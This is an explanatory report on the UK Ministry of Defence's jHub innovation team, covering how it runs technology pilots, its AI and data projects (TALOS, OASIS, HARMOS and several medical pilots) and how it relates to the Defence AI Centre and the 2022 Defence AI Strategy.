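# UK Defence jHub's AI and data projects and its links to the Defence AI Centre

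## What is jHub, and how does it test new technology?

jHub is a small innovation team in the UK's Ministry of Defence. It looks for technology that companies already sell, often to customers who have nothing to do with defence, and pays for short trials in which military users put it to work. jHub calls these trials pilots. The team belongs to Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, which is responsible for specialist capabilities that the Army, Navy and Air Force all rely on, such as intelligence, cyber operations, special forces and deployed medical care. When jHub began in 2017 the command's name was Joint Forces Command. It became Strategic Command in 2019 and took its present name in 2025. jHub works mainly for people in this command, but it also takes on problems from the rest of defence.

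### Why the command set it up

Military procurement is slow, which is a particular problem for software and other technology that changes every year. A project can take five to six years from bid to delivery, according to *Same, Same but Different?*, a 2025 commentary by Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst for RUSI, a London defence think tank. A start-up may have gone out of business before the first payment arrives.

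In Joint Forces Command's *Innovation Charter*, jHub's founding document, the commander proposed to gain an advantage mainly by repurposing or combining technology from elsewhere in defence and from civilian industry. jHub was to be the first phase, a marketplace where companies would offer products to solve users' problems. A proposal had to lead to a demonstration or an experiment within weeks or months, and the commander ruled out scientific and technical research. Pathfinder International reported that General Deverell, who led the command at the time, said jHub could "disrupt current process" by taking up approaches from the private sector.

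Flying Officer Chris Middleton, a trainee pilot who spent 16 months at jHub while waiting for the next phase of flying training, made the same case. In *The jHub. Who?*, Middleton (2020) argued that Britain's adversaries were adopting new technology at an arguably more effective pace, and that a large organisation needs a disruptive unit inside it for the same reason that Kodak or Blockbuster needed one. The business parallel is loose, since the armed forces cannot lose customers to a rival as Blockbuster did, but it explains why jHub uses terms such as "value propositions", "scouts" and "funnel", much of which it took from management books.

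Middleton's posting was also fairly typical of how jHub finds its people. Its staff in central London are a mix of serving military personnel, civil servants and contractors. Strategic Command's *Focus On* (2025) describes them as a small group of innovation project managers, some of whom come from industry. The central role is the innovation scout, who finds out what problems users have and then looks for a supplier with a solution. One scout, Flying Officer Toby Andrews, an RAF weapon systems officer, told Strategic Command (2024) that the solutions range from language models to drones. Specialists in contracts, finance, security and integration support the scouts. Military officers can also join as fellows, under a scheme that jHub's *Innovation Fellowship Launches* (2022) advertised as a 24-month posting, extendable to 36, on projects deliverable within a year. A fellow may well leave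 before a product that did well in a pilot reaches routine use.

AI has been on jHub's list of interests since at least 2018. That year jHub (2018) named six focus areas:

- artificial intelligence
- autonomy
- data analytics
- simulation
- behavioural sciences
- blockchain

Parts of the list are dated, most obviously blockchain, and jHub's work now extends beyond it. By July 2026 jHub had a medical branch, jHubMed, whose *Project List* (2026) included 22 pilot projects, ranging from AI for drafting health risk assessments to cooling for overheated military dogs.

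jHub's preference for finished products has stayed constant. Defence officials grade maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in use. In jHub's *About us*, the team places itself at the high end of that scale and leaves the middle to the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a ministry body that funds less mature inventions. So when jHub tries an AI tool, it is usually testing whether an existing product works for a military user, with military data and security rules. The underlying technique should already have been shown to work.

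### From a problem to a pilot

jHub's projects start in one of three ways. Most start with a user who has a current problem, and scouts then search for the best available product. Others start with a theme, which is either a direction in which the organisation wants to change or a need it expects to have later. The rest start when a scout finds a product that could matter a great deal to defence and then has to find users who want it. This third route risks what Middleton calls "solutioneering", which is becoming attached to a product and then looking for a problem to fit it. To guard against this, jHub does not take any technology forward without what it calls user traction.

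The route also affects how jHub buys. For a problem or a theme, staff work with the user to refine the requirement and then choose a lawful way to buy. They may use an existing government framework contract, run a competition on the public tender service, or buy from a single supplier if they can justify it. For a technology, scouts approach companies directly and meet them through trade events, investors and start-up accelerators. jHub does not have an open channel for large numbers of companies to pitch to it.

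The founding plan was quite different. In the charter, the commander wanted competition to come from testing ideas side by side, "rather than through the traditional route of defining our requirements" and inviting bids. jHub now spends a fair amount of effort defining requirements for most of its projects. The change is probably sensible, because procurement law applies to small teams too, but it means jHub has to find ways to work quickly without skipping the competition.

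Much of that speed is meant to come from a four-stage process that takes in many ideas and drops most of them. In the first stage, **rapid evaluation**, jHub checks whether a supplier's product matches a user's problem. The scout pitches the project to the rest of the team using a mission model canvas, a one-page template that sets out who would benefit, what they would gain and what it would take to deliver. If the team thinks the project is promising and suited to jHub, it assigns commercial, financial, security and integration staff.

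Next comes the **opportunity assessment**, in which an internal panel decides whether to fund a pilot. The panel considers desirability (do users want this?), feasibility (will it work technically?) and viability (does it make sense as a business proposition?). A non-executive director, someone from outside the daily management, checks that the process is sound. If the panel approves, jHub funds the pilot at once without further approvals, provided that the cost falls within its delegated authority, which is the amount of public money it can commit without asking anyone higher up. *About us* doesn't state that amount, so it is hard to tell how large a project jHub can start on its own.

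In 2018, jHub aimed to get from a good balance on those three questions to a pilot in 30 working days, or six weeks, which is very quick for a defence ministry. Hüsch and Terhorst report that the US Defense Innovation Unit, the model for many such bodies, aims to award prototype agreements in 60 to 90 days and averages 120. The two periods may not start at the same point, and jHub's figure is a target rather than a measured average.

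The user and the supplier agree on the length of the **pilot**, usually one to six months. Users try the product, the supplier changes it in response, and they try it again. This is meant to produce evidence, both numbers and users' own accounts, to help somebody decide whether to buy the product. A pilot that shows a product is useless has still served this purpose, and costs much less than a full contract.

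jHub describes itself as "taking more risk than the wider MOD typically would", and the charter explains why. The commander had a low appetite for the risk that jHub as a whole would produce nothing useful. To avoid that, jHub should pursue more proposals than it could deliver and accept a high risk that any single one would fail. This reasoning concerns wasted effort and money, and does not justify taking risks with users' safety or the law.

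A portfolio of this kind only works if people are willing to stop projects, which they often find hard to do. Mikey Hayes, another scout, told Strategic Command (2024) that a project manager has to be "somewhat emotionally attached" to a project, because otherwise "you would probably cancel it in an early stage." That may well be true of anything new in a large bureaucracy, and it is a good reason to have a panel and an outside director make the decision at the second stage.

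### Who pays after the pilot

The last step is to put a successful pilot "in service", which here means that the armed forces use it routinely and its funding continues. jHub does not make this decision itself. In 2018, jHub said it took successful pilots to the command's Innovation Board, chaired by the commander, for "significant delivery and funding decisions". The board met every three months, or sooner if necessary. By 2020 Middleton was describing an Innovation Sub-committee, also chaired by the commander, whose endorsement jHub sought to move a new capability "to core", meaning into the command's normal business. Middleton thought this direct access to the commander set jHub apart from other innovation hubs.

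jHub needs such a line because its own money and authority cover little beyond the experiment. A tool in service needs licences, support, training and security accreditation for years, and the organisations that will use it hold the budgets for these. The charter deliberately widened this gap by letting proposals enter the pipeline without an identified source of funding for eventual delivery. This lets jHub try products quickly, since nobody has to secure that funding before testing them. But the funding must then be argued for at the end, when the pilot may be over and the supplier waiting. The commander hoped to reduce this problem by seeking co-funding early from other parts of defence.

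The arrangement was still much the same in January 2025, when Strategic Command wrote that the team runs projects "with the goal of securing funding for the most successful pilots". A tool that succeeded in a pilot therefore did not necessarily enter service. In 2018, as in the charter, jHub itself counted an innovation as a success only when it delivered capability to users.

### jHub after the 2025 reorganisation

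On 1 July 2025 the ministry announced two changes relevant to jHub, both set out in *Defence Reform* (2025), a written statement to the UK Parliament. The first was to rename Strategic Command to reflect its leadership in cyber operations, following that year's Strategic Defence Review. The ministry cited more than 90,000 attacks on UK military networks in two years, all below the threshold of open conflict. The new name was to take effect on 1 September, according to 3D Printing Industry's *UK establishes 400 million innovation body to accelerate defence technology adoption*.

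The second change was UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), a new organisation meant to combine the ministry's innovation bodies into one. It started with a ringfenced budget of at least £400 million a year and a deadline of July 2026 for full operation. UKDI's *A new era for Defence Innovation* lists DASA and "Command Innovation Hubs" among the bodies it would bring together, but doesn't name any hub. A week later, *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025), from the technology trade association techUK, listed "J-Hub" among UKDI's parts.

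Despite this, jHub has remained the command's own team. In November 2025 the defence minister Al Carns answered a parliamentary question about jHub's role, saying that it serves users across the renamed command and "works closely with" UKDI (Carns, 2025, *Defence*). That wording suggests jHub is not part of UKDI. In May 2026 the government's register of organisations still listed *jHub Defence Innovation* as "live", with the ministry and the command as its parents and no successor. That entry was last updated on 2 September 2025, two months after UKDI's launch. jHub's government home page listed the same parents in April 2026.

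Outside partners describe jHub in the same way. *Automated audio capture and transcription for Defence wargaming* (2026), a call for proposals from HMGCC Co-Creation, a partnership of government engineers and defence scientists, introduces jHub as the command's "central innovation hub". *Defence Health Innovation with jHubMed* (2026), a July briefing from the health technology trade association ABHI, uses nearly the same words. EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* (October 2026) names UKDI as part of the ministry's new innovation area but does not name jHub.

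The most likely explanation is in techUK's article, which lists J-Hub as part of UKDI but adds that the commands' innovation units "will remain in existence" while UKDI directs and funds their work. If so, jHub stays in the command with its staff and users but gets its priorities and money from UKDI. As of late 2026, it is well supported that jHub remains in the command. The claim that UKDI directs and funds it rests on techUK's account of the plan, and Carns's answer did not mention money.

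The ministry's statement put UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) in the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the ministry that buys and supports equipment. The Ministry of Defence's official description of the group, *National Armaments Director Group*, confirms this. Hüsch and Terhorst mistakenly placed UKDI under the renamed Strategic Command, which would have made it jHub's close neighbour. The mistake may have arisen because the ministry announced the new body and the new name together. By October 2026 UKDI belonged to an innovation area under a new director general, Anthony Reeves, with £1.6 billion for defence innovation over four years, equal to the promised £400 million a year. UKDI was running competitions under its own name by November, though this does not prove that it met its July deadline in full.

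jHub's location matters because, if UKDI does now pay for the commands' hubs, a body outside the command has a say in which pilots start. techUK welcomed the clearer lines of command as a solution to duplication. Hüsch and Terhorst were more cautious. They argued that independent hubs are wasteful but can explore different solutions with different suppliers, and that too much coordination can commit everyone to the same approach. Their concern applies fairly strongly to jHub, whose founders planned from the start to pursue more proposals than it could deliver.

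## Which AI and data tools has jHub tried, and what came of them?

Public sources link at least eight AI or data projects to jHub by name. The best documented are TALOS, which uses AI to help guard military bases; OASIS, which gathered COVID-19 symptom reports for the health service; and HARMOS, which is meant to draft medical plans. The other five are medical pilot projects with little public detail. jHub and the ministry have published a fair amount about the aims of the three main projects, but apparently no evaluation of any of the eight. The sources are contract notices, press releases and ministers' answers, which show what the government bought and sometimes whether it went live, but not how well it worked.

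### Project TALOS: guarding overseas bases

TALOS started at RAF Akrotiri, a British air base in Cyprus. The experiment used Sentry Towers, sensor towers from the American defence company Anduril Industries, to detect intruders on the ground. Defence Online reported that the aim was to see whether the towers could work with the base's existing command and control network, which commanders use to receive information and give orders. Anduril later said that this first phase gave an "initial understanding" of the towers and their usefulness at active air bases. It is unclear from this whether the integration worked, but jHub thought well enough of the towers to buy more.

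For the second phase, the ministry announced a £3.8 million contract on 10 September 2021 to trial a fuller system. Joint Forces News carried the press release as *UK Programme TALOS Award For Anduril Industries* (2021). The contract was for one year with an option for a second, covering September 2021 to September 2023.

The system depends on Lattice, Anduril's software. According to Scott's article for the defence publisher Janes, *UK Strategic Command explores AI-based force protection under Project TALOS*, Lattice takes in data from Sentry Towers, ground sensors and a small surveillance drone called Ghost 4. The devices share data over a mesh network, in which each device can relay data for its neighbours, so losing one link need not cut off the rest. Lattice then combines the data, so if a tower and a ground sensor both detect the same person, it should show one moving track instead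 of two. Machine learning helps classify what the sensors detect, for example as a person or a drone, and the system keeps tracking it.

The system does all of this without a human, then alerts an operator and presents options for "mitigation or engagement", which means warding the threat off or attacking it. According to the public descriptions, the operator decides how to respond, but that choice is among options the software offers and is based on its classification of the object, so a wrong classification could easily lead to a wrong decision.

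The most useful results would therefore be how many real intruders the system missed and how many false alarms it raised, but neither figure is public. General Sir Patrick Sanders, who then led Strategic Command, said the technology would identify and assess threats "in nanoseconds", which is best read as "very quickly" rather than as a literal speed.

jHub did not hold a competition for the contract. In the Ministry of Defence's *Project Talos Phase II* (2021), a notice that told possible rivals of the planned award, officials argued that only Anduril could supply what they wanted. A few large defence companies had similar integration software, but theirs was less mature, and nobody else combined such software with a set of compatible autonomous sensors. Officials did not expect any single supplier to match the whole offer within five years. They also wrote that the system, if it succeeded,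 could be "as transformational for the character and conduct of war" as mechanisation, flight and wireless communication.

The first part of this argument is reasonable, though hard to check from outside. The officials also said Britain would lose its edge if allies or adversaries adopted the system first, which is a reason to hurry but is irrelevant to whether other suppliers exist. The United States was already ahead. Breaking Defense's *UK Signs Up For Anduril AI Base Defense Technology* reported that the Pentagon had signed a similar Lattice subscription in July 2021, the month before the British notice.

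jHub was also testing the subscription itself, as part of its work on what it called a Sustainable Tech Adoption Model. It paid to use the equipment, with software updates and support included. Paul Hollingshead, who ran Anduril's UK and NATO business, told Breaking Defense that the company had to keep improving the system if it wanted to keep the subscription. This suits software well because a base doesn't get stuck with the version it first bought, but the protection may disappear when the payments stop. The contract also required Anduril to integrate SAPIENT, the ministry's own software for networking sensors, which might make it easier to add other companies' equipment later.

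In *701579389 Project Talos II* (2021), the Ministry of Defence recorded a final value of £3,736,687.50 and gave "lowest price" as the award criterion, which means little with one bidder. Four months later, in *701579389 Project Talos II* (2022), it raised the value by 13% to £4,217,271.70 to pay for more hardware subscriptions. Users may have liked the equipment and wanted more of it, or jHub may have underestimated how much it needed.

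In October 2023 jHub and Anduril began a third phase, called ENTRELAZAR. Anduril's announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Industries Awarded GBP17M MoD Force Protection Technology Contract* (2023), put the contract at £17 million over 31 months, potentially rising to £24 million. But the government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2024), lists Project ENTRELAZAR at £6,323,364, from 10 October 2023 to 31 March 2026.

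Phase II cost about £2.1 million a year. A £17 million contract would cost about £6.6 million a year, roughly three times as much, while the register's figure works out at about £2.6 million a year, a modest increase. The figures may differ because the register shows a single order under a larger agreement, since it classes the award as a call-off from a framework. Neither Anduril nor the ministry has publicly explained the difference.

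It is also unclear whether TALOS was still a trial by then. Hollingshead had said in 2021 that the second-phase system would go live on an operational base, not only on a test range. By July 2024 the ministry was saying in Contracts Finder that TALOS "provides enhanced security" to British forces in Cyprus, at sites including Akrotiri. It described several layers of sensors and "effectors", meaning equipment that acts on a threat. Yet UAS Vision's *Anduril Industries Gets UK MoD £17M Force Protection Technology Contract* reprinted the third-phase press release, in which the stated purpose was still to experiment and to inform future capabilities.

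TALOS therefore seems to have been protecting working bases while the ministry still treated it as an experiment, which makes it the AI project that came closest to entering service with the armed forces. But being in service also requires continued funding, and the last known contract period ended on 31 March 2026. There is no public sign of a successor contract, so it is not known whether the system is still in use.

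### Project OASIS: symptom data for the health service

OASIS had a civilian user, which is unusual for jHub. In spring 2020, companies and academics were running apps and websites where people could record their COVID-19 symptoms, and each held only part of the data. The Open Data Institute studied these trackers that year and found that they rarely coordinated, and that when they did, it was generally because a government had intervened. NHSX, the unit then responsible for the health service's digital policy, commissioned jHub to bring the British data together.

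OASIS was a data pipeline, and most of jHub's work was making the data safe to share. No source describes it as using AI. According to NHS England's *Project OASIS*, the app providers sent selected data on symptoms such as fever and coughs, but no names or precise locations. jHub deleted any free text that might identify someone, checked the data for security problems and removed errors. jHub said it also removed duplicates before passing the data to NHSX (*jHub support NHSx to securely share COVID-19 symptom data*, 2020). The health minister Bethell told Parliament that the health service would then combine the data with its own to understand how the virus was spreading (*Contact Tracing*, 2020).

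Removing names to protect privacy probably made the data less useful. Identical records are still easy to spot, but it is hard to tell whether one person has reported the same cough to two apps. People who download a symptom tracker may also differ from those who don't. So the combined data would have been better for showing that symptoms were rising in an area than for counting how many people were ill.

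OASIS got past the planning stage. In May 2020 jHub listed seven app providers, all of which had been through an NHS assessment. NHS England lists an eighth, the COVID Symptom Study, better known as the ZOE app. In September 2020 another health minister confirmed in *Contact Tracing* (Dorries, 2020) that OASIS was receiving ZOE's data through a research databank. Dorries added that OASIS took only the fields it needed and did not use app users' self-reported test results.

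The public record doesn't show what difference OASIS made. Andrew Buckley, a scout in jHub's medical branch, called symptom tracking "a forecasting super power", but no published forecast or decision can be traced to OASIS. Its cost and the number of reports it handled aren't public either. The record does indicate that jHub got several competing data providers to supply one government user within months, during an emergency.

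### Project HARMOS: drafting medical plans

A medical operations plan sets out what could harm troops' health on a deployment or exercise and what care they will need. Drafting one takes five days, according to *Pj HARMOS*, a planning notice the Ministry of Defence published on 12 December 2025. jHub wants to produce a first draft in about 30 minutes using agentic AI, which chooses its actions and tools as it works through a multi-step task.

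A planner would enter the location, number of people and planned activities. The tool would search reports from past exercises, other historical data and open sources, then draft a plan that highlights the main risks and includes perspectives for different roles. It would also help write healthcare risk assessments. Planners would then correct and share the draft plan.

The planned pilot would last three to four months and involve about 50 medical and non-medical planners. jHub wants to see measurable time savings for the senior medical officers responsible for risk assessments. It also wants evidence of data lineage, meaning that a reader can trace a statement in the draft to the record it came from. Without lineage, a careful reviewer would have to repeat much of the research and would lose most of the time saved.

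The overall speedup depends heavily on how long the review takes. If five days means 40 working hours, producing a first draft in half an hour is 80 times faster. If a human then spends *r* hours checking and correcting the draft, the overall speedup is 40 ÷ (0.5 + *r*).

| Hours of human review | Total hours | Times faster than 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 80 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
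| 16 | 16.5 | 2.4 |

With one working day of review, the gain is about 4.7 times. Making the AI faster would hardly help, because even an instant draft would only raise the gain to 5 times. This comparison may slightly understate the gain, since colleagues presumably also check plans written without the tool. If that check also takes 8 hours, the old process takes 48 hours and the gain is about 5.6 times. But some of the five days may be spent waiting for other people to reply, and the AI wouldn't necessarily shorten that wait.

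Even a fourfold gain would be worthwhile if the drafts are good. A plan that omits a serious risk is worse than one that takes longer to write, and the omission may be harder to notice in a well-written draft. The notice calls for "validated" drafts and better accuracy but doesn't set a standard for either. The tool also searches past reports, which won't include hazards that nobody recorded.

The estimated value is £700,000 before tax. That would be £14,000 per user if it all went on the pilot, but the ministry doesn't separate the cost of the pilot from that of any later work. HARMOS also departs somewhat from jHub's preference for finished products. The ministry told suppliers to be ready to build their solution on its Rapid Development and Innovation Platform, an Amazon-based cloud service that already has security accreditation. Using the platform should save time on approvals, but building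 on it makes the pilot partly a software development project, so more can go wrong.

The 30 minutes is a target, and nobody has published a test of it. The ministry planned to open the competition in late January or February 2026. In July 2026 jHubMed still wrote of an "intent to use" agentic AI, and no award notice has been found. As far as the public record shows, HARMOS has been planned but not contracted or tested.

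The July description is also narrower. It mentions only healthcare risk assessments and, of the medical officers listed in the December notice, only the most senior. This may just be a shorter summary. If jHub has cut the scope, that was probably wise, since it is easier to judge whether a tool handles one kind of document well.

### The other medical pilots

jHubMed's July 2026 list includes five more projects that involve AI or data:

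- **BESSO** gathers lessons from past activities, now scattered across separate systems, into one searchable store and uses AI to analyse them. The pilot covers medical lessons only.
- **PHOBOS** uses machine vision, meaning software that interprets images, to detect disease earlier in military working horses.
- **VERITAS** provides live translation "on the edge", which means on or near the user's device instead of in a distant data centre.
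- **SYNTHESIS** links sensors to monitor several casualties at once, so that medics can keep updating who needs treatment first.
- **COEUS** collects and analyses data on brain health after head injuries or exposure to blasts.

Of the 22 projects on the list, jHubMed describes only BESSO, PHOBOS and HARMOS in terms of AI. VERITAS almost certainly uses AI too, since modern machine translation depends on it. SYNTHESIS and COEUS could work using ordinary statistics, so counting them as AI would require more evidence.

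BESSO and HARMOS overlap because both are meant to make old reports useful to future planners. A good store of medical lessons is the kind of material HARMOS needs for its searches. Combining the two would make sense, but there is no public indication that jHub plans to.

None of the five has a published result, cost or contract. All five are on a list of pilots, but their trials may not have begun, because the same list included HARMOS when jHub only intended to use the technology.

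### What entered service

The clearest case of a jHub product in regular use is not an AI tool. In its January 2025 account of the team, Strategic Command named three successes, none of which it presented as AI. EFFINGO builds replicas of enemy one-way attack drones so that forces can practise defending against them. SPIELBERG simulates battle effects for training without live or blank ammunition. ROSETTA is a nine-day immersive language course.

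The command left out TALOS, which was well into its third phase by then, perhaps because it didn't count as recent or because the command preferred not to advertise how it guards its bases. Three examples are too few to show that jHub's AI projects do worse than the rest, but they suggest that AI was a smaller part of jHub's work than the publicity around TALOS implies.

Of the three, only SPIELBERG has stated users: the Army, the RAF, the Ministry of Defence Police and training regiments. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, jHubMed still had a SPIELBERG project among its pilots. That version includes the effects of drone strikes and prepares military dogs for battle, so it may be an extension of a product already in use. Alternatively, several units may have been using SPIELBERG before anyone had agreed to fund it permanently.

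## How does jHub fit with the Defence AI Centre and the 2022 Defence AI Strategy?

jHub isn't part of the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which the ministry set up to promote AI across the armed forces and coordinate the work. jHub finds products and tries them with users, whether or not they involve AI. The DAIC deals only with AI, and much of its job is to give other teams advice, standards and shared services. On paper, that makes jHub one of the many teams the DAIC exists to help. This is an inference from each body's stated job, because the DAIC and its partner organisations don't mention jHub when they describe the centre.

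### What the DAIC is

Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, announced the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre in November 2020, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's report *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). The Centre's website dates its creation to the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 review of defence and foreign policy. The two dates don't really conflict, because Johnson was giving Parliament an early account of the same review.

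The DAIC reached "initial operating capability" (a first usable version) in April 2022. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), published in June, records that the DAIC had passed this milestone but, 35 pages later, lists reaching it as an immediate priority.

The DAIC sums up its functions as "champion", "enable" and "innovate". Championing means making the case for AI inside the ministry and helping people understand it. Enabling means providing common services, good practice and experts to teams that want to use AI. Innovating means developing AI projects and scaling them up. This last function is the closest to jHub's work.

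The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) is a federation, with a core team drawn from organisations that remain separate. These are Defence Digital, which runs the ministry's IT; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl); and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the ministry's equipment agency. Air Commodore David Rowland was the DAIC's chief when it launched, according to Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre*. Hugh Woodward of DE&S led its headquarters and strategy team from April 2023, according to DE&S's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. Drawing staff from existing organisations gave the DAIC expertise quickly but didn't make it easy to find. When MPs asked company executives in early 2024 where it was based, the executives weren't sure it had premises.

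jHub is not one of the three partners, although it belonged to the same command as Defence Digital. The DAIC, Defence Digital and DE&S don't record any joint project, shared platform or exchange of staff with jHub in their accounts of the centre. The accounts are short, and two teams in one command could easily cooperate without announcing it. Still, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre does name an innovation body that helps it meet inventors, and that body is DASA.

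The DAIC, DASA and jHub duplicate some of each other's work. A small company with an AI product could approach the DAIC's industry team, one of DASA's regional advisers or a jHub scout. The DAIC has also held an event, DAIC Connect, to teach smaller firms how to work with defence. Having several offices to approach may help a company that one of them has turned down, but a newcomer has to work out which office has users, which has money and which can only give advice.

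It is unclear who runs the DAIC in late 2026. Its website still places Defence Digital under Strategic Command, a name the ministry dropped in 2025. That line seems not to have been updated since the reorganisation, so it is poor evidence of the current structure. If Defence Digital has moved, jHub and the DAIC no longer share even a parent command.

### Who does what under the Strategy

The Strategy gives no single person or body ownership of AI in defence. Head Office, the ministry's central staff, sets overall policy. Within it, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, created in 2018, writes the rules on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk. The DAIC leads on technical questions, organises work that crosses departmental boundaries and provides central tools. The commands and other budget holders choose the AI that suits them and deliver most of the projects. Strategic Command also had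 to make sure that AI systems work together across land, sea, air, space and cyber operations.

jHub fits among the deliverers, but its boundary with the DAIC is blurred. The Ministry of Defence also made the DAIC a "delivery agent for strategic, joint or cross-cutting AI challenges", and jHub's parent command exists largely to provide joint capabilities. A translation tool that all three services could use might reasonably go to either body. The Strategy contains no rule for deciding which one should take it.

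At a House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee hearing in March 2024, the chair, Emma Lewell-Buck, listed jHub with the DAIC, Defence Digital, Dstl and the Future Capability Group among several bodies "all trying to co-ordinate AI adoption across MoD" (*Oral evidence*, 2024). That overstates jHub's role, because running pilots doesn't give it authority over what other teams do. The confusion is understandable, though, because Defence Digital, Dstl and the Future Capability Group are the DAIC's partners.

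Lewell-Buck then asked who was in charge. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, said that the Secretary of State was ultimately responsible and that Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, was responsible day to day. Lincoln described the policy unit, the chief information officer and the military staff who oversee capability, but didn't mention the DAIC. He also said the policy unit was responsible for "championing" AI, a job the Strategy gives to the DAIC. That may have been a slip in a long answer, but his account gives little reason to think the DAIC was at the centre of decisions.

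Lincoln called the arrangement "hub-and-spoke", meaning that the centre sets policy and standards and each budget holder delivers what it needs. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of Strategic Command, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that users with an urgent mission want to buy their own cloud service and software and get going. But if everyone does that, he explained, the ministry pays for the same things many times over and ends up with systems that can't exchange data.

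jHub is on the fast side of this trade-off by design. Its planned HARMOS pilot shows one sensible compromise, because suppliers would build on a cloud platform that the ministry already has. That is the kind of common service the Strategy was meant to encourage, although it isn't clear whether the DAIC has any part in running it.

### AI Now and AI Next

The Strategy divides AI technology into two groups. "AI Now" is mature technology that the armed forces can get quickly and use with little or no adaptation. "AI Next" is cutting-edge research that might eventually give them a decisive advantage in war.

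For AI Now, the ministry planned for local teams to find or develop products, copy techniques that already worked in the private sector and buy commercial software where they could. The DAIC would keep the overall programme coherent. AI Next carries more technical and policy risk, so the ministry expected to lead it centrally, at least at first through its science and technology programme.

jHub almost certainly belongs with AI Now. No official source appears to classify it this way, but the match is close. Strategic Command described jHub as focusing on mature solutions and "dual-use" technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Strategy's advice to build prototypes, test whether they are useful and drop failures quickly could also be a description of a jHub pilot.

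TALOS fits AI Now well because it mainly combines data from several sensors, and the Ministry of Defence listed data fusion for surveillance among the opportunities for AI Now. Officials also assumed that most commercial AI Now products would be suitable for global competition, whereas AI Next might need suppliers based in Britain. jHub's purchase from an American company is consistent with the assumption about AI Now.

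HARMOS is harder to classify. In June 2022, AI that could search old reports and draft a plan by itself was not yet a mature product. By the time jHub published its plan for HARMOS in December 2025, companies were selling such systems widely. The boundary between mature AI and what the Strategy called AI Next had already begun to move when the MPs took evidence. The software company Palantir told them that other armed forces and private companies were already using several AI Next capabilities. Faculty, a British AI company, said progress in large language models had made some of the Strategy's main assumptions obsolete. Both companies sell AI to governments and benefit if ministers think they are falling behind, but the companies were right that the boundary was moving.

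So jHub can stay within AI Now and still adopt much more capable systems each year by waiting for companies to finish them. This is a good reason not to treat AI Now as the safe category, since the label describes a product's maturity and has little to do with the harm it could cause. A commercial system that suggests how to respond to an intruder at a military base can do more damage than an experimental one that sorts invoices. The Ministry of Defence did recommend starting with projects that are simple in technical, ethical or operational terms, which is a better test, but the division into Now and Next isn't based on it.

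jHub also accounts for only a small share of defence AI projects by number, which the two categories don't show. The ministry counted over 200 AI-related research and development programmes in 2022, while jHub has about eight known AI and data projects. The comparison is rough because research programmes and pilots are different kinds of work.

### The coding course

The clearest documented link between jHub and the Strategy is training rather than pilots. In a passage about AI careers, the Ministry of Defence promised new career paths that would build on "best in class" schemes, and gave "Jhub coding training" as its example from defence. jHub appears nowhere else in the Strategy's running text.

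The passage describes a planned link between jHub and the DAIC. The Head of AI Profession, the official responsible for the new career paths, was to be part of the DAIC. If the ministry followed its plan, someone at the DAIC should have reviewed jHub's course and learned from it. There is no public evidence of whether this happened.

Neither jHub nor the ministry seems to have published what the course taught, how many people took it or whether it still runs, so the praise rests on the ministry's word. The Strategy mentions jHub's course in only three words in brackets, but gives a separate panel to a data science programme run by Defence Intelligence, describing its postgraduate training, expert mentors and access to real data.

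The Strategy covers innovation hubs in general in more detail. It advises the rest of defence to copy good practice from the hubs while planning for a product's long-term support "from the outset". The advice on long-term support is awkward for jHub, whose charter left the question of long-term funding until later.

### The gap between plans and delivery

In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the ministry had a "say-do gap" on AI. Ministers and senior officers called the technology transformative, but the ministry still treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest". Witnesses had told the committee that the ministry awarded few AI contracts and that few AI tools got beyond small experiments.

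Many of these witnesses worked for companies that wanted more contracts, among them Anduril, the supplier of TALOS. But much of the Committee's case doesn't depend on their evidence. The ministry had promised a cloud service for data classified as Secret by the end of 2022 and missed that deadline, although Lincoln said a version on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023. The ministry had also told every command to respond formally to the Strategy within six months. Two and a half years later it wasn't clear which had done so, and only the Army had published a full AI strategy of its own.

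jHub's own command planned something more piecemeal. Copinger-Symes told the MPs that it would probably publish separate approaches for areas such as intelligence, logistics and medicine. The medical one would matter most to jHub, since nearly all its recent AI projects that are publicly known are medical.

The ministry argued in its defence that AI is too widespread for one measure of success. Cartlidge compared AI to computers and gave the example of AI that helps maintain Wildcat helicopters, where the result is more aircraft available to fly. This is a fair point about the department as a whole, but the helicopter example also shows that individual projects are easy enough to measure. jHub's pilots are supposed to produce this sort of evidence. If jHub published even a few results, whether successes or failures, MPs could judge progress from those rather than from speeches.

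The Committee thought the Strategy's aims were right but found no clear plan for reaching them. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told the MPs that an implementation plan existed but the ministry had not made it public. The ministry had also promised to refresh the Strategy after two years, by about June 2024. In January 2025 the MPs reported that the new government had not said whether it would revise or replace the Strategy.

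Some witnesses wanted the strategy updated, but Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought any new version would be out of date as soon as it appeared. That is a much better argument for a shorter strategy with frequent updates than for leaving the 2022 document in place. The Ministry of Defence's web edition is still the June 2022 text, labelled with the government that published it but with no notice of a replacement. The ministry may have changed its approach through other documents without withdrawing this one.

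The Committee welcomed the DAIC but doubted that it had much influence. The DAIC's head was a one-star officer, the most junior grade of general or equivalent, and techUK said it was unclear whether the DAIC could tell the services what to do. The MPs recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, lead the change. They also wanted Strategic Command, jHub's parent command, to keep AI development coherent across the services, which would have given the command a much larger role.

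The House of Commons Defence Committee's most relevant finding for jHub was that the ministry was good at supporting experiments and prototypes but struggled to turn them into equipment that the forces use widely. Its evidence for this was about DASA, whose grants had led very few small companies to larger commercial success. jHub's record looks similar from outside. The DAIC can't solve this with advice and shared software alone, because successful products also need long-term funding.

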